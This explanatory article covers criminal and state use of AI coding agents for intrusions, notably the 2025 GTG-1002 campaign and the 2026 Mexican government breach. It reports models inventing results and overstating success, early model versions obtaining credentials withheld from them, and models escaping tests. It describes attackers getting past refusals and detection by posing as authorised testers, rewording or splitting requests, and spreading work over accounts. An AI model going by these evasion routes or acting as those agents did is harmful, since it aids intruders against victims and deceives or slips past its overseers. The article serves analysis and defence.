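# Misuse of AI coding agents for cyber intrusion, and what it should mean for model releases and policy

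## What coding agents do and what an intrusion consists of

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write and run code, read the results and continue towards a goal with little supervision. Programmers use these agents to find faults, add features and tidy up old software. Breaking into someone else's computer involves much the same process, and since 2025 spies, criminals and people with little technical training have also used the agents for that. The companies that build the models have responded by banning some users and holding back some models, and a few legislatures now require reports of serious incidents.

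### How an agent works

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), an AI agent responds to a request by taking a long series of actions and adapting them as it goes, whereas an ordinary AI tool returns one output.

Coding agents work in a simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, the coding agent of the AI company OpenAI. The user types a goal, and a program on the user's computer sends it to the model with a list of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back so that the model can use the result in its next response. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single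 instruction.

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, gives the example of a programmer who asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The programmer specifies only the goal, and the agent chooses each next step based on the result of the previous one.

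A model by itself can only return text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools and memory by running its commands and keeping a record of what has happened so far. When the record grows too long for the model to take in, the scaffold replaces it with a summary. The scaffold can also start extra copies of the model, give each a smaller job, and collect their findings. It also sets how often a person has to approve an action. Claude Code users choose a mode. In one, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In another, a second automatic system, instead of a person, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones.

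A scaffold can extend what a model does by dividing work among many copies of it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's security researchers use this approach to find flaws in widely used software. They run many copies of one model side by side, each starting from a different file, and a final copy checks whether a reported flaw is real and worth attention.

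That work was defensive, but an attacker would do very little differently. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand what the code does in a case its makers overlooked, reproduce the fault, try something and see whether it worked. Someone who wants to exploit the flaw follows nearly all of the same steps and differs only at the end. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train its model Claude Mythos Preview to break into software. They say the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. The two skills can develop at different times, though. A month earlier, the company had described a previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

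Security specialists call such abilities dual use because they serve both attackers and defenders. Many organisations pay penetration testers to attack their systems with permission and report the weaknesses they find, so a request to test a weakness may be legitimate. The same test is a crime without permission, and the code does not show whether permission was given.

### The attack lifecycle

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, together with what the intruder does once inside. Someone planning to break into an office to read a locked-away file might first walk round the building, noting the doors and who uses them. The equivalent step in an intrusion is reconnaissance, which means working out which of an organisation's machines face the internet and what software they run.

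The next step is entry. An intruder may get in through a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never meant to allow. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. Many intruders don't need a flaw because they have a stolen password.

Intruders seldom reach what they want as soon as they break in. They first collect credentials (passwords and their digital equivalents) and try them on other machines to get further into the network, which is called lateral movement. Then they search for valuable data, sort it and copy it out, a step known as exfiltration. Some also leave themselves a way to get back in later. Criminals may lock the owner's files, or threaten to publish them, and demand money.

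This sequence has several names, including the attack lifecycle, the kill chain and the cyberattack chain. Investigators often describe it using ATT&CK, a public catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE that groups attackers' known methods under 14 broad aims.

The result of each phase determines what to try next. This is the same loop that a coding agent runs, which is why a break-in suits such an agent better than one might expect. But a break-in also takes many steps, and agents struggled with long tasks for some time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February, found that AI systems on long attack sequences ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors without help. Progress since then has been quick. The British government's AI Security Institute, which has tested models on such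 tasks since 2023, says that two years before its spring 2026 tests, the best models could barely finish beginners' exercises. Claude Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks when it was directed to attack and given access to a vulnerable practice network.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September account of cases the company had disrupted, places the greater danger in the intrusion as a whole, which attackers can now carry out faster, against more targets and with fewer people. Public discussion tends to focus on the exploit, the code that gets an attacker into a system, but that step can be quick. Most of the time goes to trying credentials and finding out what data each system holds.

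### Three degrees of involvement

News reports use "AI-powered attack" for anything from a badly spelt email that a chatbot corrected to a break-in that ran overnight while its owner slept. Two questions sort these out: who chooses the next step, and who carries it out? (A model "chooses" here only in the sense that its output determines the next command.)

| Degree of AI involvement | Who chooses the next step | Who carries it out |
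|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A person | A person |
| Assistant to a human operator | A person | The agent |
| Orchestrator under human supervision | The agent, within limits a person sets | The agent |

PentestGPT, a program for security testers, is an adviser. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), it suggests strategies and writes code, and leaves the tester to act on them. An agent in a case that Anthropic reported in the summer of 2025 was an assistant. It worked inside victims' networks while people directed the operation throughout. An orchestrator plans, sequences and carries out several phases of an intrusion, and people step in at a few points, as in the espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators in that campaign picked targets and approved the most consequential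 moves.

*Cybersecurity AI* uses a finer scale of six levels, modeled on those for self-driving cars. They run from no tools at all to a system that needs no human in any circumstances, which the paper still called aspirational in mid-2025. Public accounts of intrusions usually lack the detail needed to assign one of these levels. *CAI Fluency* (2025) distinguishes plain automation from working in partnership with an AI system and from using AI as an agent. This distinction is useful because a script that tries to break into a thousand systems overnight carries out every step itself, but its author chose all the steps beforehand, so it doesn't count as orchestration under the test above.

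Some cases don't fit neatly into any one of the three degrees. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report used agents that monitored and rebuilt its hacking tools without waiting for instructions, but the group directed parts of the intrusions. It makes more sense to grade each phase of such an operation than to give the whole operation one label. Percentages also need care, because a reader told that AI did most of the work learns who carried out the steps but may not learn who chose them.

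In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described people and AI systems working together as the normal arrangement, and knew of no real attack that AI had run from end to end. By September, Anthropic was reporting that most of the operations in its selection involved "direct execution or orchestration", with people setting the targets and reviewing what the agents took. That phrase covers both assistants and orchestrators, so we can't tell from it how many of the cases were orchestrated. Anthropic also selected the cases because they were notable.

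### Misuse, unsanctioned action and attacks on the tools

Misuse is harmful use of an AI system by a person who intends the harm, for example when a thief tells an agent to copy a company's customer records.

An unsanctioned action is a harmful step that no person asked for. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that early versions of the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. Cases where models have broken out of tests also count as unsanctioned actions.

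The third thing is an attack on the coding tool itself, where the agent or its owner is the victim. In this attack, called prompt injection, a stranger hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them against its user's interests.

These three problems need different remedies. Banning an account stops a thief, but an agent that oversteps while working for an honest user needs training, tighter permissions and no contact with anything irrelevant to its task. Whoever runs the tools must protect them from attack with ordinary security measures. A single case can combine two of the problems, as when an attack on one customer's AI access lets criminals misuse the model against others. In a case that Anthropic described in September, criminals stole a company's access keys for AI services from the firms that supplied its software, and spent about three weeks using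 one of the keys to attack other organisations.

### What a developer can see and stop

Most of the strongest models run only on servers that their developers control or rent. In the loop Bolin describes, the program on the user's machine sends the conversation to those servers at every round, including the goal, the commands and their output. The developer can therefore check a request before the model answers it and, where it keeps records, review everything an account has done.

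Safeguards build on this access. The most basic is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. A misuse classifier is a separate automatic system that monitors inputs or outputs and flags or blocks those that look dangerous. It can also redirect requests, as on Claude Fable 5, where Anthropic had its classifiers send suspect security requests to an older, less capable model. Identity checks allow developers to relax restrictions for legitimate users. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a programme through which Anthropic lets verified defenders continue dual-use work that its safeguards would otherwise restrict. If these safeguards fail and an investigation finds misuse, the developer can ban the accounts, warn the victims and inform the authorities.

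None of these measures is reliable alone, so developers combine them. Attackers have got past them by disguising their purpose and by splitting a harmful job into parts that look innocent individually. Stricter classifiers catch more of these attempts but also block more work by honest users. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers on the later Fable 5.1 would still block some benign or borderline work, because the company preferred a wide margin of safety.

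A developer can also see only how its own models are used, so if an intruder switches between two companies' agents, each company sees only part of the intrusion. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not store their data, which leaves less of a record to search afterward.

Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. A user can run the whole loop on their own hardware, so the developer sees none of the requests. Classifiers on the developer's servers, identity checks and bans do not apply, because they were never part of the model. Refusals are part of the model, but Bengio and colleagues note that further training can remove them, and that a developer cannot recall downloaded copies or make anyone install a fix. The scaffold is also available, because OpenAI publishes the code for Codex and the program works with any compatible server.

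Developers can apply one safeguard before release by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite, this withstood later tampering ten times better than defences added after training. But it seems to work best on broad areas of knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous viruses. If skill at intrusion comes from skill at programming, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, it is hard to see what a developer could remove without also making the model worse at programming.

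### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI system than with the best alternative. In its September report, Anthropic uses the word a little differently, to mean the harm done with AI compared with the harm done without it, and considers speed, scale and depth.

How much a model adds to the number of intrusions depends on what it is compared with. In a made-up example, a gang can break into two companies a month with ordinary tools, five with a free downloadable model and six with the best model on a developer's servers. The hosted model adds four break-ins a month compared with having no AI, but only one compared with the free model. If the developer banned the gang and it went back to the free model, the ban would prevent one break-in a month. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to model releases, and call the extra danger a new model adds to what already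 exists "marginal risk". They also warn that a series of releases can greatly increase the danger even if each adds only a little to the one before.

Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group an AI system and another only the internet, then comparing how the two do on the same task. Real intrusions have no comparison group, so an investigator who sees what an attacker did with an agent has to estimate what the same attacker would have managed without it. A rise in reported attacks may also partly reflect better detection. An agent may have saved a practised team some weeks, while a beginner might not have broken in at all without one. Bengio and colleagues judge that some of the people now stealing data with AI would probably not have tried without it.

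## The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from organisations around the world and blackmail them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data, rather than locking the victims' files, and demanded payments of $75,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more.

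Claude Code was involved in every phase. It searched the internet for vulnerable systems, collected credentials inside the victims' networks, and extracted and sorted their records. It then analysed each victim's finances to suggest a ransom amount and drafted the ransom note. Anthropic concluded that one person with an agent could now have the impact of a criminal team.

Anthropic's accounts of how much the criminal decided do not quite match. In August it wrote that Claude Code had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told an interviewer that the model was "executing the operation end-to-end" (quoted by OODA Loop). By November Anthropic was saying that people in the same case "remained very much in the loop directing operations". These accounts could both be true if the criminal set the goals and the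 agent worked out the details. But Anthropic changed its emphasis once it had a more autonomous case to compare with this one, which is a reason to give more weight to the details of the second case than to the company's descriptions of how autonomous it was.

### Detection and attribution

In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's automatic detection systems flagged suspicious activity, and the company's staff began to investigate. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies the dangerous abilities of AI models, told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that this happened within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity (House Homeland Security Committee, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Until then, the operators had avoided notice by disguising where they were connecting from, spreading the work over many accounts and passing it off as authorised security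 testing.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It published its findings on 13 November and named the group GTG-1002. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, including into major technology corporations and government agencies, but named no victims and gave no exact count. Some people mistook the number of targets for the number of victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by reporting that at least 30 organisations were breached.

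Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Graham pointed to technical evidence from the network the operators used to hide themselves, and to targets that resembled those of earlier Chinese operations. The operators also worked Chinese office hours, stopped for lunch and took Chinese national holidays off. Klein told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese state groups, and that Anthropic had further evidence it could not disclose. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

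Office hours are weak evidence, since they fit anyone in the same time zone and a careful impostor could work the same hours. The overlap in infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot check it. MITRE has added the campaign to its public catalogue with the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". Its entry follows Anthropic's account closely and cites one source for all the techniques it lists, so it isn't a second investigation.

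### Who did what

Before any intrusion, people built the scaffold that Anthropic calls an attack framework. This software divided an operation into small jobs, gave them to copies of Claude, tracked progress and controlled when the operation moved to the next phase. It also connected Claude to ordinary open-source penetration-testing tools. Klein called the framework the hardest part of the system and said it took a lot of human labour. Once the framework was built, an operator could enter a target and start the process with a click.

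Anthropic divides what followed into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked each target and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Surveyed several targets at once and listed their systems and possible weak points | Reviewed the findings |
| Entry | Found a vulnerability, wrote and tested an exploit, and used it after approval | Approved the move from survey to attack |
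| Spread | Collected credentials, worked out what each one opened and moved between systems | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Theft | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved the final selection |
| Records | Documented the operation throughout | Used the records to resume work and plan further steps |

While surveying some targets, the agent catalogued hundreds of services without human guidance. It kept a separate record for each target so that several operations could run in parallel for days. Anthropic found that the agent acted most autonomously in the theft phase. Some evidence suggested that the operators later passed their access to other teams, who would have continued the spying after the first intrusion had achieved its purpose.

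People made only the few most important decisions, which Anthropic estimates at perhaps four to six per hacking campaign. Within those limits, the agent chose the next step as well as carrying it out, so it was an orchestrator under human supervision on the scale set out earlier. Klein stressed the limits. After a survey, for example, Claude did not test for weaknesses until a person had reviewed the results.

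It isn't clear why the operators kept these checks. Graham told the House Homeland Security Committee that the attack still needed a person at various points. But a spy agency might want to approve each escalation even if its AI agent could manage alone, because the agency would have to answer for a clumsy move against a foreign government. A single approval could also cover many steps. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, the person comes in at the end, after the agent has logged in, extracted account details, created a way to return and sorted the results.

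### What "80 to 90 percent" could be measuring

The report's most quoted claim is that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic says it inferred this from the operation's pace, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it has not published a calculation. Readers can roughly check the claim against two examples in the report that include times, one of finding and exploiting a vulnerability and the other of the database theft.

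| | Finding a way in | Stealing from a database |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's time | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 6 hours |
| Operator's time | 2 to 10 minutes | 5 to 20 minutes |
| Agent's share of the time | 86 to 99 percent | 86 to 99 percent |
| Steps listed for the agent | 14 | 9 |
| Steps listed for the operator | 2 | 2 |
| Agent's share of the steps | 88 percent | 82 percent |

The agent's share of the total time is lowest when the agent is quick and the operator slow. In the first example, it is 60 minutes out of 70, or 86 percent. The share is highest, at 99 percent, when the agent takes four hours and the operator two minutes. The middle of each range gives about 95 or 96 percent. So if Anthropic was measuring time, its headline figure understates the agent's share in its own examples, which would be odd given that critics accuse the company of exaggerating.

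Counting steps fits better, because both examples then fall between 80 and 90 percent. Graham's written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee also refers to a share of the campaign's tasks. But the count depends on how finely one divides the work. Anthropic lists "reviews" and "approves" as the operator's two steps, but someone could count them as one, or split a database search into five. When Graham spoke at the same hearing, he described the figure as a share of the work that people previously had to do. That is a different quantity, and calculating it would require an estimate of how people would have done the work.

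None of these measures includes the work of building the framework. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer spent 80 hours on it and the group then carried out both of Anthropic's examples against each of ten targets. Using the midpoint of each of Anthropic's ranges, the agent would have worked for 65 hours, the operators for about three and the programmer for 80, so the agent would have done 44 percent of the total hours. Against a hundred targets its share would be 85 percent, because most of the human labour is in building the framework and each further target adds very little.

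Anthropic also cited the agent's speed as proof that it was working autonomously. Its summary first gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second, but the next day Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate perhaps a thousand times lower. Even the corrected rate is faster than a person can type, so software was sending the requests. But simple scripts have worked faster than people for decades, so speed alone can't show whether the agent or its operators chose what to do next.

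Klein and Graham have also estimated that the agent, under one human operator, did the work of a team of about ten, though Graham called this estimate preliminary. It is closer to what a defender wants to know because it is about uplift.

### Invented results

Anthropic found that the agent frequently overstated what it had achieved and sometimes made up data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check every result carefully, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

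If the operators spent long hours weeding out false credentials, the few minutes of review in Anthropic's examples, used in the time comparison above, may describe runs that went well. Anthropic does not say how often runs went badly.

In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray (2025), a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, suggested that invented results may explain why the group got into so few of its targets. Other possible explanations are that large technology companies and government agencies are hard to break into, and that Anthropic began banning the accounts within weeks. Nobody has published how many of the same 30 targets an experienced human team would have entered in that time, so it is hard to judge the agent by its low success rate.

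### The sceptics and the replies

Many security specialists criticised the report, most often for what it left out. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether they were attacked, and he found nothing in it that a defender could act on. Murray points out that organisations Anthropic did not contact could not find out whether they had been victims too. A researcher who writes as djnn complained in The Stack that readers could verify very little of the report.

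Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later confirmed that the company had collected such traces and taken steps to pass them to partners, including rival AI developers. These statements answer the charge that Anthropic had kept the evidence to itself, but private sharing helps a mid-sized company outside those agreements less, and it doesn't help readers who want to test the account. Indicators can be published in such cases, as the security firm Volexity had done a month earlier with its report on a group, probably Chinese, that used language models.

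Jen Easterly, former head of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted more detail. In remarks quoted by CyberScoop, Easterly asked which tasks AI had really sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the results were. Indicators of compromise would not have answered these questions about uplift.

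A second criticism concerned the group's methods, which Beaumont noted were all off the shelf and already detectable by defenders. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 percent figure and said that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Mitrokotsa saw the campaign as a hybrid operation in which people supervised the critical decisions.

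The group used common tools, and Anthropic never claimed that the techniques were new. It argued that if a group can get this far by coordinating software that anyone can download, others can soon do the same. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial and that the worrying part was that the AI largely ran the orchestration. Anthropic later gave the operation the maximum score of 100 on its own risk scale, although the group's range of techniques was no wider than that of many medium-risk actors.

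Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. A defender whose systems can already detect these tools needs no new defence against this group, but may face many more such attempts if one operator can run several at once. Anthropic's account does not show whether scripts could have done as well. Scripts can survey a thousand systems but are much worse at reading an unfamiliar database and judging which records a spy would want, so AI seems most likely to have brought a real gain in the theft phase.

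Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the agent could have done the work. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic's own account partly addresses this objection, since it describes months-old automation techniques, heavy preparation, frequent errors and few successes. The AI Security Institute's later tests, in which Claude Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks, cannot show what an older model did in September 2025, but they make the account easier to believe.

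Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture. LeCun's reply accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security had claimed that one of its models could find complex vulnerabilities. A researcher, Sean Heelan, pointed out that in the example the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix.

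Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its product look capable, and a political interest in rules that would burden some rivals more than itself. LeCun's employer released open-weight models and had the opposite interest. Anthropic's report also includes details that a marketing department would probably have left out, such as the admission that the group escaped notice long enough to launch its campaign, and the finding that the agent frequently overstated its results. The report could still be accurate despite Anthropic's interests, and the practical remedy is for someone else to examine the evidence, which outsiders without a sharing agreement have not been able to do.

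Some observers found it strange that Chinese spies would use an American service that monitors its customers when they could run a model of their own. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the group wanted Washington to see what it could do. This is hard to reconcile with the operators' efforts to hide. Graham gave a simpler explanation, that they used an American model because American models were the best available.

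By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had included the case in the *International AI Safety Report* as a real incident involving "semi-autonomous" capabilities, with people intervening only at critical decision points. That wording is milder than Anthropic's "largely executed without human intervention", but it describes the same division of labour. The report synthesises existing evidence, and much of its evidence on attacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses. The case's inclusion therefore shows that a large panel of experts found the account credible enough to use, but adds no new evidence about what happened.

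### The reaction in Congress

On 26 November, Axios first reported that the House Homeland Security Committee wanted to question Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (*Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*, 2025). In a letter signed by three Republican chairmen, the committee argued that the case mattered because it showed what a well-resourced state group could do with commercially available American AI, even when the provider had strong safeguards and responded quickly (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). The chairmen also wanted to examine how attackers might use similar techniques against large cloud systems, and how the same abilities could help defenders.

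The letter repeated Anthropic's claim that the attack had run largely without human intervention. The accompanying announcement, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), used the more careful phrase "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its full title. The letter's account of the operation relies entirely on Anthropic's report and press coverage.

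Graham appeared for Anthropic at the hearing on 17 December, alongside witnesses from Google, the encryption company Quantum XChange and a venture capital firm. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who presided, asked whether the incident was an early warning. Graham replied that it was the clearest evidence yet that sophisticated state groups would seek out these models. He added that the group behind the incident had used no new methods of attack.

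Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, pressed Graham on why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham cited the group's efforts to evade safeguards. Magaziner thought a request for help finding vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately, though honest security staff make the same request every day.

Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether a person or software had found the attack, and learned that it took both. He also worried that the attackers might be watching how Anthropic fixed the problem so they could do better next time. Graham agreed that sophisticated groups were already preparing for the next model. Dale Strong of Alabama asked how much the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency could see of such incidents, and Graham did not know. Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma wanted to thank whichever part of the department was working with Anthropic, but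 Graham could not name it. These last two exchanges were perhaps the most revealing of the morning, because one of Anthropic's main requests to Congress was for better channels between AI developers and the government.

Graham told the House Homeland Security Committee that three things should happen at once: government testing of models for dangerous abilities, faster sharing of threat intelligence, and more effort to get AI tools to defenders. He also asked for continued limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. Democrats eagerly took up the chip limits because President Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell China some of its powerful chips. Magaziner asked why the United States would supply them two months after such an attack. Shri Thanedar of Michigan cited the case in arguing for renewal of the law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats, which was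 due to expire at the end of January.

Members of both parties accepted Anthropic's account of the attack. At the hearing, nobody asked how the company had arrived at the figure of 80 to 90 percent, which Brecheen cited, or asked to see the indicators that security specialists had wanted a month earlier. Magaziner asked what rules would guarantee adequate safeguards on commercial models, and Royal Hansen of Google answered by describing his company's voluntary security framework.

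### Why Anthropic goes on releasing such models

Anthropic raised the obvious objection itself. If people can misuse its models on this scale, why continue to develop and release them?

Anthropic answers that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence. It says that sophisticated attacks will happen anyway, and that defenders who have a capable model with strong safeguards will be better able to detect and disrupt them and prepare for the next ones. As evidence from this case, it says that its own investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data the operation had produced.

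Graham said at the hearing that many models already available could soon support a similar attack. This implies that one developer's restraint would not protect anyone for long. The only long-term answer he saw was to use models to outpace the attackers. Hansen added that the world has far more defenders than attackers, so the same automation could favour defence if defenders adopted it. Anthropic also wrote that having the abilities available was not enough, and urged security teams to start experimenting with them and developers to keep investing in safeguards.

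This argument supports giving defenders a strong model. It needs two more premises to justify selling the same model to anyone who registers: that general release helps defenders more than attackers, and that a release restricted to verified defenders would leave out too many people who need protection. Anthropic argued for neither in November 2025.

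## Intrusions reconstructed by outside investigators in 2026

A coding agent's scaffold saves the conversation on the user's machine, so an attacker who runs an agent usually leaves a log there of each instruction and command. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes a large collection of such logs that Cisco researchers gathered from Claude Code, Codex and similar tools. In 2026 several attackers left their logs where strangers could find them. Outsiders could then study an intrusion without relying on the company that supplied the AI, as critics of Anthropic's November report had wanted to do.

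### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found an attacker's conversations with Claude accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*. Gambit published a first account in late February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April. It concluded that one person broke into at least nine Mexican government organisations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit was launching as a company at the time, so a spectacular discovery was good publicity.

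SOCRadar, another security firm, summarised the technical report in *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which dates the preparations to November. The attacker set up a project for the agent, with written instructions, before accessing any live system. An early target was the federal tax authority, SAT. Claude refused at first, but the attacker got round this by presenting the work as authorised security testing and rewording requests. About 40 minutes after the first refusal, the attacker was running code on a government server.

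Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* treats those 40 minutes as the time it took to override Claude's safeguards, which suggests that they stayed off afterwards. But it quotes Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, who wrote that Claude refused or resisted certain requests throughout the campaign and sometimes requested evidence of authorisation. Portnox, a company that sells network access controls, says, citing the same report, that the attacker abandoned some approaches. The refusals made the attacker work harder and blocked some approaches, but they did not stop the campaign.

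The attacker used two companies' models for different jobs. Claude Code worked inside the victims' systems, where it wrote and revised exploits and ran commands. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, analyzed technical data that a program had collected from 305 of the tax authority's servers, and returned 2,597 reports. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said the reports showed the operator "exactly which internal targets to attack next" (quoted in Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*). The attacker then gave the reports to Claude. On the scale set out earlier, GPT-4.1 was an adviser.

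Security Affairs reports that the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude stopped being helpful, whereas SOCRadar describes a settled division of labour between the two. Both may be right about different times. Either way, OpenAI's servers received descriptions of a network, while Anthropic's received the requests used to carry out the break-in.

SOCRadar's list of the losses, with the technical details left out, runs as follows.

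| Organisation | What the attacker took or reached |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records and 52 million directory records |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million property-owner records |
| Jalisco state | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims, and control of the state's virtual servers |
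| National Electoral Institute | 13,800 voter card records |
| Michoacán state | 2.28 million property records |
| Monterrey water utility | 8,500 procurement and bidding records |
| Tamaulipas state | The system that manages staff accounts |
| Mexico City health department | An email server |

At the tax authority, the attacker also built a way to look up taxpayers in the live data and a service that forged official tax certificates with genuine details. Simpson thought the attacker may have wanted to create fraudulent identities. He pointed out that someone with the same access could have deleted everything.

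Of the victims, the water utility resisted the attacker best. The attacker got into its office network in January, then tried and failed to reach the systems that run its physical equipment, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Dragos, a firm that specialises in industrial systems, helped Gambit with this part of the investigation. Its report *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker used commercial AI tools to identify and target the utility's industrial systems. SOCRadar attributes the utility's resistance to up-to-date software, good maintenance and careful handling of passwords, none of which is a defence against AI in particular.

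### What the prompts and commands show

Gambit counted 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that the agent ran in response, across 34 sessions on victims' systems. An average session had 32 prompts and 156 commands, so the attacker typically gave an instruction, let the agent take about five steps and then gave another. In the Chinese espionage campaign, people made perhaps four to six important decisions in the whole operation. A prompt may be trivial, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but the operator in the Mexican case was clearly at the keyboard a great deal. The agent seems to have acted more as that operator's assistant than as an orchestrator.

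However, this average can hide large differences between prompts. A session in which 31 prompts led to one command each and a single prompt led to 125 would produce the same figure, though the agent would have been working alone for most of it. Retries also raise the count. In one episode Claude edited a script eight times in seven minutes, and a clumsier agent that needed more attempts would have had a higher ratio. We also can't tell from the ratio who thought of each step. Five commands could carry out five detailed orders in one prompt or be the agent's own answer to a vague request.

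Gambit also found that Claude Code generated about 75 percent of the remote commands. If the 5,317 commands are that 75 percent, the total was about 7,090, and the attacker typed or scripted the other 1,770 or so. If the attacker's prompts also count as actions, the attacker performed about 2,860 actions to the agent's 5,317, and the agent's share falls to 65 percent. The 75 percent and the 5,317 may not cover the same set of commands, so this calculation only illustrates how much the agent's share depends on what is counted.

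More important, Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacker compromised several of the victims manually. AI's large share of the commands across the whole campaign therefore doesn't mean that it broke into every network. A person can break into a network by hand and then use an agent to run hundreds of commands inside it.

Portnox concludes that AI made a skilled attacker faster but did not make anything newly possible. SOCRadar notes that the attacker asked for explanations of unfamiliar systems and used the answers to keep going. Both can be true, because nine organisations run many kinds of systems, and an expert in one kind may be close to a beginner in another. Both firms sell conventional defences and so have reason to say that these would have worked, but the water utility case supports them. The counts do not show what the attacker would have managed without AI in the same seven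 weeks.

### Conflicting counts and an official denial

In March, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* reported at least ten government agencies as victims, including one financial institution. The April count was nine government organisations. The two counts would match if the earlier one meant nine agencies plus a financial institution, but ThaiCERT described the institution as one of the agencies. The April count is safer to use because it comes from the fuller investigation and is supported by a list of names.

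Most accounts describe a single attacker, but Live Science refers to a small group. A log of typed input can't show how many people took turns typing.

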